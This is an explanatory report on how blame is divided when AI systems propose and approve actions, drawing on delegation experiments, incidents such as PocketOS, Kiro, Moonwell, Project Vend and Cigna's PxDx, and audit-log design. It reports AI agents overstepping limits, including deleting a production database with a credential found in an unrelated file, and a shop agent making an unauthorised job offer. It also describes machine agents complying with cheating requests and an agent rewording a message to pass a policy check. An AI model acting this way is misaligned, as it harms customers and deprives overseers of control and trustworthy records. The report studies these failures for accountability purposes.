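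Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for delegating. When the disadvantaged players could deduct points, 56% of first players delegated, compared with 17% when they could not. Delegating also earned the most, an average of 5.93 points after deductions, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. Over ten rounds, the share who delegated rose from 53% in the first half to 66% in the second, while the deductions showed no trend. A deployer could likewise learn to add an approver to shift blame away from itself.

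*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which people repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as a spreading of responsibility, in which people who delegate feel less responsible and agents feel that they are only carrying out orders. An approval step between two AI systems can similarly make their developers feel less responsible if each treats the other's product as the one that really decides.

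### A measure of responsibility based on risk

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a formula for responsibility. Each player's share is the amount by which that player's action raised the probability of the bad outcome, divided by the total increase that all the players caused. The formula assigns no responsibility to chance. It predicted deductions better than theories based on unequal outcomes or on intentions.

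In the hospital example, the formula oddly assigns more responsibility to a mistaken approval when the checking agent is more reliable. Suppose an overdose is very unlikely until the ordering agent proposes 50 mg, and certain once the checking agent approves it. If the checker misses 5% of such orders, the proposal raises the risk from about zero to 5% and the approval raises it from 5% to 100%, so the approval gets about 95% of the responsibility. If the checker misses 95% of such orders, the approval gets only about 5%. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, the proposal and the approval would each have a degree of responsibility of 1 in either case.

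If jurors reason this way, they will put more blame on the developer of a good checker that failed once than on the developer of a checker that approves almost everything. That would be a poor incentive for developers. However, the formula treats software as a player. If the checker counts as chance, like the die, its share of the blame goes back to the people who chose to rely on it.

### An intermediary with no choice

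People can punish someone less for acting through an intermediary, even when the intermediary has no choice. In *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), 64 people played a game in which one player could split $10 with a poorer player or sell the right to split it to a third player. A fourth player could then reduce the first player's earnings. First players who kept the whole $10 lost $5.22 on average. Those who sold the right for $10 lost $4.30, or 18% less, although the buyer had to keep all the money to cover the price, so the poorer player got nothing either way.

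Sellers also lost little for what their buyers did. When a first player sold the right for $5, the seller lost $0.78 if the buyer shared the other $5 and $1.27 if the buyer kept all of it. The fourth players responded mostly to what the seller had earned from the sale, and much less to what happened to the poorer player.

Coffman found the leniency even among the 46 participants who expected a sale to make the outcome less fair, so ignorance of that effect does not explain it. Coffman also found weak evidence that people who had sold the right themselves were more lenient towards other sellers. A manager who relies on automated approvals every day might likewise be more lenient towards another department that does the same. However, in a variant where the first player decided whether to let the third player take money, involving the third player made no significant difference to punishment.

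### Machines as intermediaries

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates. The study's 149 participants solved picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would decide another participant's bonus. For 76 of them the delegate was a person, and for the other 73 it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as people did. The participants whose bonuses depended on these choices could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4.

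After a failure, people who had delegated to another person received an average of €0.83, compared with €0.73 for those who had relied on their own work, but the difference was not significant. With a machine delegate, the averages were €1.30 and €0.85, a significant difference (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment. However, the evidence that machines deflect more blame than people is weak. Finding a significant effect for machines but not for people does not show that the two effects differ, and a direct comparison calculated from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.2.

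In Feier and colleagues' experiment, unlike in Zurich, delegating to a person also had no clear benefit. One likely reason is that the delegates in Zurich chose to be selfish, while these delegates made honest mistakes. The hospital's checker also made a mistake, so Feier and colleagues' experiment is the closer comparison.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, measured how honest people were when they delegated a task to a machine. Participants earned more by reporting higher die rolls. In the first study, with 597 people, about 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The proportion fell to about 75% when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report them, 50% when they chose its training data, and 15% when they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study,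 with 801 people, had similar results.

Vague instructions let people obtain a dishonest result without asking for it. The hospital's settings could work the same way. If a manager tells the checking agent to minimize delays, the agent may become more likely to approve overdoses, even though nobody told it to approve them.

Replacing a human with a machine can also remove someone who might refuse. In later studies, Köbis and colleagues found that human agents carried out about 25–40% of written requests to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money, while machine agents carried out about 60–95%. These rates are a poor guide to current systems because the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Adding an explicit ban on the specific act to the end of the user's instructions reduced compliance most.

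### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The researcher M. C. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails. Feier and colleagues describe the concern that operators could have to take the blame even for accidents outside their control.

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) supports part of this idea. Participants judged crashes in which a car with a primary and a secondary driver killed a pedestrian. When only one driver made an error, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people blamed the machine less. If the hospital's checking agent and its pharmacist both missed the overdose, people might likewise blame the agent's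 developer less.

Awad and colleagues warn that juries could therefore fail to regulate shared-control cars properly, and suggest that federal safety laws may be necessary. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology, and with it the manufacturers.

Awad and colleagues found that people were lenient towards machines when a human was also at fault, but people are not lenient towards machines in general. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* describes two studies in which participants blamed machine drivers slightly more than human drivers for the same mistakes.

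Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) report in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* that people blame drivers for crashes the drivers could not reasonably avoid. When the automation fails, drivers have difficulty taking over immediately. A pharmacist who has a few seconds for each order is in a similar position, and automation bias makes the pharmacist's task even harder.

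Feier and colleagues cite research in which people blamed humans who monitored an AI less than humans who worked alone. This finding and the crumple zone can both be true, because the crumple zone concerns how people divide blame between a human and a machine in the same accident. The pharmacist might receive less blame than a pharmacist who had prepared the order alone, but still more than the checking agent's developer, and more than is fair.

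A person who acts on an AI's proposal may not be able to shift much blame to the AI. According to *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025), people thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible when they had followed AI advice than when they had followed human advice, but punished them equally in both cases.

### When each error is likely

People are likely to blame the hospital too little when no person was involved as the order went through. The hospital may have contributed by choosing settings months earlier, and that choice is easy to overlook when an approval came seconds before the injury. Vague settings make this mistake more likely because no document contains an instruction that looks wrong.

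People are likely to blame the pharmacist too much when the pharmacist had the formal power to refuse and is named in the log, but the account leaves out what they could see and how many orders they had to clear. People may also blame the hospital too little in the same case, because investigators who have found a careless pharmacist may stop asking why the hospital relied on a checker that caught so little.

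These predictions are less certain when one AI approves another's proposal and no person takes part. Neither Feier and colleagues nor Köbis and colleagues tested this arrangement, and the latter leave teams of people and machines to future research. Jurors might split the blame between the two systems, as they would between two people, or put it back on the hospital because neither system can bear it.

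### What small games cannot show

The players in these games divided a few dollars, knew exactly who had done what and judged alone, whereas jurors hear conflicting evidence and lawyers' arguments about serious injuries and have to agree with one another. The defendants are also companies, and jurors may be harsher on a hospital than students are on one another. The car studies dealt with deaths, but their participants only read descriptions. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* notes that its neutral descriptions left out the influence of the media and other people, which would probably increase the difference in blame.

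Deductions are also an imperfect measure of responsibility. In the study of AI advice, ratings of responsibility differed between AI and human advice, but punishment did not. The games can therefore help identify the direction of a possible bias, but not its size. An investigator cannot use the 69% fall in the first player's losses in Zurich to calculate how much to raise the hospital's share of the fault.

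### Checks for an investigator

An investigator can start by imagining the same accident without the approver. The ordering agent would send the 50 mg order straight to the cabinet, and the investigator would judge how much blame the hospital deserved. If the hospital seems more to blame in this version, some fact about the approver should justify the difference, such as a high catch rate in a test with planted errors.

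Giving the two accounts to different readers is better than having one person imagine both. Participants in the Zurich game were lenient towards those who delegated even though they judged direct and delegated choices side by side.

Another test is to imagine replacing the approver with a die. A checker that catches 5% of overdoses stops no more of them, on average, than rolling a twenty-sided die for each order and blocking the order if one chosen number comes up. An investigator who would not excuse a hospital because it used the die should not excuse it because it used the checker.

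To judge the pharmacist fairly, the investigator can show the same screen to other pharmacists who have the same workload and no warning that anything is wrong. If most of them approve the order, the main fault is probably in how the hospital arranged the work. The investigator should also ask whether people would blame a program as much for approving the order with the same information.

Finally, somebody who does not know that a patient was hurt should assess the hospital's decision to connect the checker, using only documents from before the accident. This guards against the effect of luck seen in the die game, where people punished the same decision about five times as heavily when it turned out badly. It may also reveal a careless decision in another department where no patient has yet been injured.

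## Incidents in which an approval stood between proposal and harm

No court is known to have ruled on a case in which one AI system proposed a harmful action and another approved it. The law is unsettled even for an agent acting alone, as Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*. The best evidence on how approvals work in practice comes from companies' own accounts, news reports and a lawsuit that has not reached trial.

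| Incident | Proposed action | Approver | Who or what got the blame | Where the fix was made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, 2025 | Lenient treatment for customers of an AI-run shop | A managing AI agent | The models' training and the choice of manager | Instructions and procedures |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | A code change that produced a wrong price | People, after an AI reviewer had commented | First the AI co-author, then the project | An emergency borrowing limit |
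| Kiro, December 2025 | Deleting and rebuilding a working system | Unclear | An engineer's access rights | Rules on access |
| PxDx, 2022 | Refusing to pay medical bills | Company doctors, in batches | The insurer | Nowhere yet; patients want a court order |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleting a company's database | Nobody | The coding tool and the hosting company | The hosting company's deletion process |

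### Project Vend

Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom and had a version of Claude named Claudius run it. Claudius lost money in the first phase, partly because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, they added a managing agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour Cash's approval.

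Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the manager denied more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. That implies more than 800 approvals, or about 89% of requests. As with Codex's 99%, the rate alone can't show whether the manager was careless, but other figures help. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, which on its own would suggest a strict manager, and the number of free items fell by half. However, refunds tripled and store credits doubled, even though both gave up all the revenue from a sale.

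The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the manager. Claudius and Seymour Cash ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Anthropic suspects many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which made them treat customers like friends.

The manager also missed a legal problem. An engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with payments between the two sides if the market price moved. A 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law.

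In many of the tests of coding agents, the approver made a mistake because somebody had withheld part of the request, but Seymour Cash had all the terms of the contract. It also wrote the terms it was supposed to check. A deployer that wants an independent check should keep the approver out of designing the deal.

In another incident, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone, it replied that the offer would need the CEO's approval anyway. Claudius was not laundering responsibility, because it has no moral responsibility to avoid. But a company that gave a customer the same answer would be excusing an offer it had already made by citing an approval that had not happened.

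Claudius could also be wrong about who the approver was. During a vote on the manager's name, employees persuaded it that a colleague called Mihir had won, and it announced that Mihir was now the actual CEO. The people running the experiment had to restore Seymour Cash to the job. In a real business, the software should determine who can approve an action, with no input from the proposer.

The losses stayed inside the experiment, so nobody had to compensate an outsider. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. Firmer instructions also reduced unwise discounts. Anthropic introduced newer models and better tools during the same phase, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed. Claudius never had access to a payment system and had to go to a person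 before buying anything, which limited what a bad approval could cost.

### Moonwell

The best-documented case in which an AI system reviewed harmful code that another AI system had helped to write occurred at Moonwell, a cryptocurrency lending service where borrowers pledge tokens as collateral. Moonwell relies on software called an oracle to supply the tokens' prices. In February 2026, a code change caused the oracle to value a token called cbETH at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. Loans backed by cbETH then appeared to have almost no collateral, which allowed other users to repay small amounts of debt and seize the tokens.

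According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, borrowers lost 1,096 cbETH this way, worth about $2.4 million at the market price. Moonwell was left with about $1.8 million of bad debt, meaning loans that the remaining collateral did not cover.

According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, a human contributor submitted the change with Claude Opus 4.6 credited as co-author, and GitHub's Copilot reviewed all four changed files and left four comments. The change then passed a human review and a governance vote, with 99.1% of votes in favour.

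Copilot commented on the change and people then approved it, so its part was weaker than a re-authorization. The human review could have stopped the change, so its degree of responsibility is 1 under Chockler and Halpern's definition. A voter with a small holding has a degree close to zero. The voters may also have looked less closely, as the second inspectors in the chemical-products experiment did, because the code had already passed two reviews.

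Krum Pashov, a security auditor known online as pashov, initially blamed the AI co-author.

ForkLog quotes Pashov's statement that Claude "wrote vulnerable code", but also reports Pashov's point that a person behind the AI checks the finished work. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the auditor later softened the criticism of Claude and also criticised the project. The auditor noted that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

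The co-author credit doesn't establish who wrote the faulty line. An investigator would need the edit history to separate Claude's contributions, which included a fix to how the code validated numbers, from the human contributor's. Blaming Claude would also do little to explain Moonwell's other losses. Protos counts three oracle malfunctions in six months, with more than $7 million of bad debt in total, which suggests a weakness in how Moonwell checks prices. A fixed rule rejecting any sudden price change of more than 50% would probably have caught the cbETH error without anyone needing to understand the code.

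Moonwell's risk manager quickly cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing. But correcting the oracle required the same approval process that had let the mistake through, with a governance vote and a waiting period that together took five days and could not be skipped. Borrowers kept losing collateral in the meantime. A deployer can avoid this delay by letting someone pause a system, or return it to its last safe state, without the full approval process required for a new change.

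### The Kiro outage

Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, caused a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, in December 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. People familiar with the matter said the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, but it had its operator's permissions, and a human error had made those broader than expected.

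Amazon rejected the newspaper's explanation. It attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It said the outage affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorization before taking any action unless the user configures it differently.

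A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times*, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that there had been at least two outages, that engineers had let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim of a second AWS outage is entirely false.

Amazon's and the newspaper's accounts of what caused the outage are compatible. The outage required both the agent's choice to delete the environment and the access that let it do so, so both pass the but-for test. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have deleted the environment, but to show that the AI made no difference, Amazon would need evidence that an engineer working on the same problem probably would have deleted it.

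Amazon's statement also leaves open whether anyone approved the deletion. If Kiro asked for permission and an engineer agreed, that engineer decided on this particular action, and an investigator should ask what the prompt showed. If someone had configured Kiro to proceed without asking, it acted on standing permission, and the investigator should ask who granted it. Yet another person may have set up the engineer's access, and "user error" could describe a mistake by any of them.

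Amazon was both the developer and the deployer, so it could not pass the loss to another company. But it also offers Kiro to customers, which gave it a commercial reason to blame an access setting instead of the product. An engineer blamed in such a case may be in a moral crumple zone, depending on whether the engineer knew how much access the agent had and had a realistic chance to stop it.

After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an AI agent. The rule could also apply only to granting access, in which case a colleague would review the standing permission, but nobody would necessarily review a later deletion.

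Reports of a second sign-off rule are disputed. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a *Financial Times* report about outages in Amazon's retail business. It said junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's response to 11 March, three weeks after its first rebuttal.

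In that response, Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. It said that only one of the retail incidents involved an AI tool and that AI-written code caused none of them. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. A senior engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki might have approved it too. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which would help anyone who relies on it, whether or not their changes need a second person's approval.

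### Cigna's PxDx system

The health insurer Cigna made a list of tests and treatments that it would cover for particular illnesses, and its PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") software flagged claims that did not match. Company doctors then signed off on the denials. A court has since ruled on whether their approval counted.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that rate, 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and that a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna gave its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled.

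Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of the patients affected. His doctor ordered a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, which confirmed the diagnosis, but Cigna refused to pay because it considered the test medically unnecessary. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying van Terheyden's records did not show an earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then examined his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

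Cigna defends PxDx as a way to pay correctly coded claims faster and to identify others that the company has a right to deny. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that having doctors review every rejection individually would be inefficient and add to the cost of medicine. Patients can appeal, as van Terheyden did, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% would, which makes appeals a poor substitute for a working check at the start.

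Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they call the doctors' approval "superficial rubber-stamping". Cigna replies there that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It also says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

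Cigna's description of what the doctors reviewed does not mention patients' medical records. From the information it lists, a doctor could confirm the software's finding that the codes didn't match the policy, but could not easily tell whether an unusual patient needed the test anyway. More time would therefore have helped only if the doctors had also opened those records.

Cigna's health plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. It held that the plans could not reasonably mean that software may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

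California law also allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. The court found that, if the patients' allegations were true, the software was making the denials, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each one could not even oversee the software.

In this preliminary ruling, the court had to assume that the patients' allegations were true. It allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue but dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six patients could not pursue the two remaining claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produced a particular letter and that there was no such letter for these three patients' insurance claims, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary.

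A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case in August, leaving two. Later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) reported that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to ask to represent a wider class, and the court had earlier set a trial for November 2027. Neither this case nor a similar lawsuit under way in Connecticut has yet produced a finding that Cigna broke the law.

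The ruling is the closest any of these incidents comes to a legal test of an approval, but it is a limited guide to AI approvers because it depends on a contract and a statute that reserve the decision for a medical professional. Most of the actions in the other incidents were not subject to a comparable requirement that a person approve them. Where such a requirement exists, an AI approver could not satisfy it, and the ruling suggests that a person who signs whatever the AI approver passes could not either.

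### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it had a problem with a login credential. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using a different credential it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held the real customer data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

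Nobody approved the deletion or had a chance to refuse it. The hosting company, Railway, accepted the credential and carried out the request immediately. Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and says that nothing warned PocketOS it could also delete data. In effect, the credential was a standing permission much broader than Crane had intended.

The agent also had written instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's explanation after the event may not reflect what led to the action, but the instructions and the deletion are enough to show that a written rule did not stop an agent with the access to break it.

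In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Brinsa (2026) uses the PocketOS case to qualify FTC chairman Ferguson's claim that audit trails have shown supposedly uncontrolled systems doing what they were told. The PocketOS agent disobeyed its instructions but stayed within the access it had been given.

The first people harmed had no part in the deletion. On the Saturday after it, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident database, describes a 30-hour outage. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules and Railway for allowing the deletion without confirmation,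 and consulted lawyers.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane had written that every Railway credential carried full access, but Abdelwahab says narrower ones were available. He concedes that the process for creating credentials didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Railway recovered all the data, including the backups that had seemed lost. Tom's Hardware thought the company appeared to admit some culpability.

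If both accounts are broadly right, PocketOS could have prevented the deletion by storing the credential where the agent couldn't reach it, Cursor by blocking the action, and Railway by asking for confirmation. Railway had the most effective remedy, because a change to its service would protect all its customers whichever agent they used.

Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but requests sent directly by software took effect at once. The company extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. Crane instead wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself. That would again make a person the approver, who might confirm out of habit. The delay would still help in that case if someone noticed the mistake within two days.

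## What the record of an approval must contain

An audit lineage is a record that links an executed action back through every approval and proposal to a responsible person or company. Such a record would make it easy to find out whether an engineer approved Kiro's deletion and who wrote the faulty line at Moonwell. A deployer has to decide in advance what to record, because later analysis usually can't recover a detail that nobody stored.

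### The fields and the questions they answer

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on how AI agents get permission to use tools. It lists what a system should establish each time an agent acts: whose authority the agent is using, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on what target and within what limits. For an approval, an investigator also needs to know what the approver could see, which rules it had and whether anyone overruled it.

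The table shows a record for the hospital's 50 mg order, with invented details. For each field, the last column gives the question that nobody could answer if the hospital had left the field out.

| Field | Entry for the 50 mg order | Question lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer, version and developer | Ordering agent 4.2, Company A | Whose product produced the wrong dose? |
| Approver, version and developer | Checking agent 2.7, Company B | Which version should an investigator test? |
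| Exact action proposed | 50 mg, by mouth, once, for patient 118 | Did the approver pass 50 mg, or did the dose change afterwards? |
| Action run | Cabinet released 50 mg at 14:07 | Did the cabinet carry out what the approver had passed? |
| What the approver was shown | The order and the ordering agent's explanation, but not the chart | Could the approver have caught the mistake? |
| Policy in force | Hospital dosing rules, version 12, with no limit for this drug | Did the approver break a rule, or did the hospital never supply one? |
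| Verdict and stated reason | Approved: "dose within safe range" | Did the approver vouch for the dose, or only find no rule against it? |
| Authority used and its limits | Hospital's standing permission to release non-controlled drugs without a pharmacist | Was this approver allowed to release this order? |
| Origin of the task | Physician's request at 14:05, with its wording | Who began the task, and what did that person ask for? |
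| Refusals and overrides | None | Was this the first attempt, or a retry after a refusal? |

If some of these fields are missing, the wrong party could be blamed. If the record doesn't include what the approver was shown, Company B could claim that its product never received the chart, the hospital could claim that it did, and neither could prove it. If the record includes only the action that was carried out, and a software fault changed an approved dose of 5 mg to 50 mg, the checking agent would appear to have approved an overdose. An investigator needs the version number to test the model that approved the order, because the developer may have since replaced it.

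Refusals are easy to leave out of the record because no action results from them. *Auditable Agents* describes an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the wording and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. A log containing only the final email would not show whether the agent had corrected a problem or found a way around the rule.

A long log can still lack a necessary field. *Auditable Agents* distinguishes the share of important actions that a record includes from the share of each action's necessary details that it keeps. A log that notes every database query but omits what the agent asked for and what came back scores perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. The paper also proves that a record can't show whether anyone broke a rule if the rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains. Suppose the hospital requires the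 checking agent to compare every dose with the patient's chart. If the log has no field for what the agent read, the result is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated".

Draft standards do not yet cover everything in the table. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops technical standards for the internet. Its draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (*AI-Auth*; Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents should identify themselves and obtain permission. The draft's minimum record includes the agent, the user or system it acts for, the target, the requested action, the decision, the time, any assessment of risk that influenced the decision, and later withdrawals of permission. It does not include the approver's version or what the approver was shown. A hospital could therefore record every item on the list and still be unable to tell whether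 its checker had a fair chance to catch the overdose. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, and a successor document has replaced that version.

The missing items matter because many logs hold enough to repeat a decision with the same model and inputs, but not enough to judge whether the right data was available or the model was fit for the job (Solozobov, 2026, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*). Solozobov's format has six groups of fields, covering a decision's context, its logic, its boundaries with other systems, evidence of its quality, human overrides, and timing. By his assessment, a system of fixed rules supplies five of the six groups almost automatically, while a system of AI agents fully supplies none. This is one researcher's analysis of types of system, not a measurement of real ones, but it fits the hospital case. A reader can see why a fixed limit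 of 20 mg led to a refusal, but can learn little from the checking agent's verdict without a record of what went into it.

### Measuring whether the chain is complete

*Auditable Agents* defines two measures of how well a record preserves responsibility. Every important step has a true chain, which runs from whatever carried out the step back to the person who began the task. An auditor follows the recorded chain backwards until a link is missing. Attribution completeness is the share of steps whose whole chain the auditor can recover:

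attribution completeness = steps with a fully recovered chain ÷ all important steps

Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the auditor reaches before the trail stops:

chain depth = total parties recovered across all steps ÷ all important steps

The three steps in the hospital case are the proposal, the approval and the dispensing. The proposal has a chain of two parties, the ordering agent and the physician. The approval adds the checking agent to the front of that chain, making three parties, and the dispensing adds the cabinet in front of the checking agent, making four. With a perfect record, completeness is 3/3 and depth is (2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 3 = 3. The table shows what happens when the record loses one link.

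| Missing link | Proposal | Approval | Dispensing | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 3 |
| Cabinet to checking agent | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 67% | 2 |
| Checking agent to ordering agent | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 33% | 1.67 |
| Ordering agent to physician | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 0% | 2 |

Losing the link to the physician breaks all three chains, because every step began with the physician's request, while losing the link between the cabinet and the checking agent breaks only one. Depth is 2 in both cases, so a deployer that reported only depth would hide this difference. The hospital should most carefully protect the ordering agent's link to whoever gave it the task.

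Both measures compare the record with the true chain, which an investigator may not know after an accident, but the hospital can calculate the measures in advance by running test orders whose origin it knows. Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because these chains end at the physician and leave out the hospital manager who connected the checking agent to the cabinet and granted the standing permission. The record therefore needs a separate field for authority.

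*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a related distinction between finding which agent caused an outcome and finding who authorised the agent's action. It describes three ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but so complicated that nobody can identify the decisive step. Better records help with both problems. In the third case, there is no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. An investigator can then attribute the harm only to the whole group of agents, however good the record is.

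*How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, found that auditors needed evidence of four connected facts to establish causes: which agent had authority for the task, which agent actually received the message and by what route, where the message was first used with real authority, and what verifiably happened as a result. Keeping more records, or more detail for each agent, was not enough without these links. On one agent protocol, records with these links let auditors identify the problem agent with scores of about 86% to 100% across five sets of tests. In the hospital, the third fact would be the moment when the cabinet accepted the approval, because the 50 mg figure could not hurt anyone before then.

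### Why "the agent decided" destroys the evidence

Systems with many agents often shorten their records. For example, a lead agent may store one sentence about a subordinate's long report. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) is a proposed design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run. Besanson warns that when a workflow reduces a subordinate's output to "the agent decided X", the record no longer shows whether the decision was delegated or autonomous.

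Suppose the hospital's log contains only the sentence "The agent decided to dispense 50 mg." The sentence would be equally true in each of these cases:

- The checking agent read the chart, calculated the dose and approved it.
- The software approved the order automatically, as it does for plans in Claude Code's agent teams.
- The checking agent refused the order and a pharmacist overrode it.
- No approver saw the order, because a standing permission covered it.

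The checking agent's developer, the hospital or the pharmacist might be mainly at fault, depending on which of these happened. The summary also uses "the agent" for two products from two companies.

Besanson proposes attaching six items to every action: the chain of people and agents behind it, the agent that chose it, the agent that issued the command, the tool, the authority in force, and the rules the system checked, with the results. When one agent calls another, the record branches, and the lead agent must attach the subordinate's entries unchanged. Without this, a deep chain suffers from what Besanson calls attribution dilution, in which every action has a name beside it but its connection to the person who started the task is unclear. Besanson argues that this distinction also matters under the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, because it determines whether the oversight was effective.

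A summary is still useful to a busy reader, as long as the hospital makes sure it points to the original entries and does not replace them.

### The confused deputy

A complete record can still mislead readers about who authorised an action. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Suppose a hospital clerk who is not allowed to prescribe drugs asks the ordering agent for 50 mg of one. The cabinet accepts the request because the agent holds a valid credential for placing orders. The credential shows that the hospital allowed the agent to place orders, but not that it allowed the clerk to prescribe through the agent.

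An approver that re-authorizes an action can be a confused deputy too. If the checking agent can open the cabinet but the ordering agent can't, a careless approval lets the clerk's request go through with authority that neither the clerk nor the ordering agent had.

An O'Reilly article describes a less obvious version of this problem. A finance assistant with access to a customer database asks a second agent to summarise some transactions. The second agent then works with customer records although no policy gave it access, which the article calls a "ghost permission". The problem is harder to trace when agents share an account, because all their actions look the same in the log.

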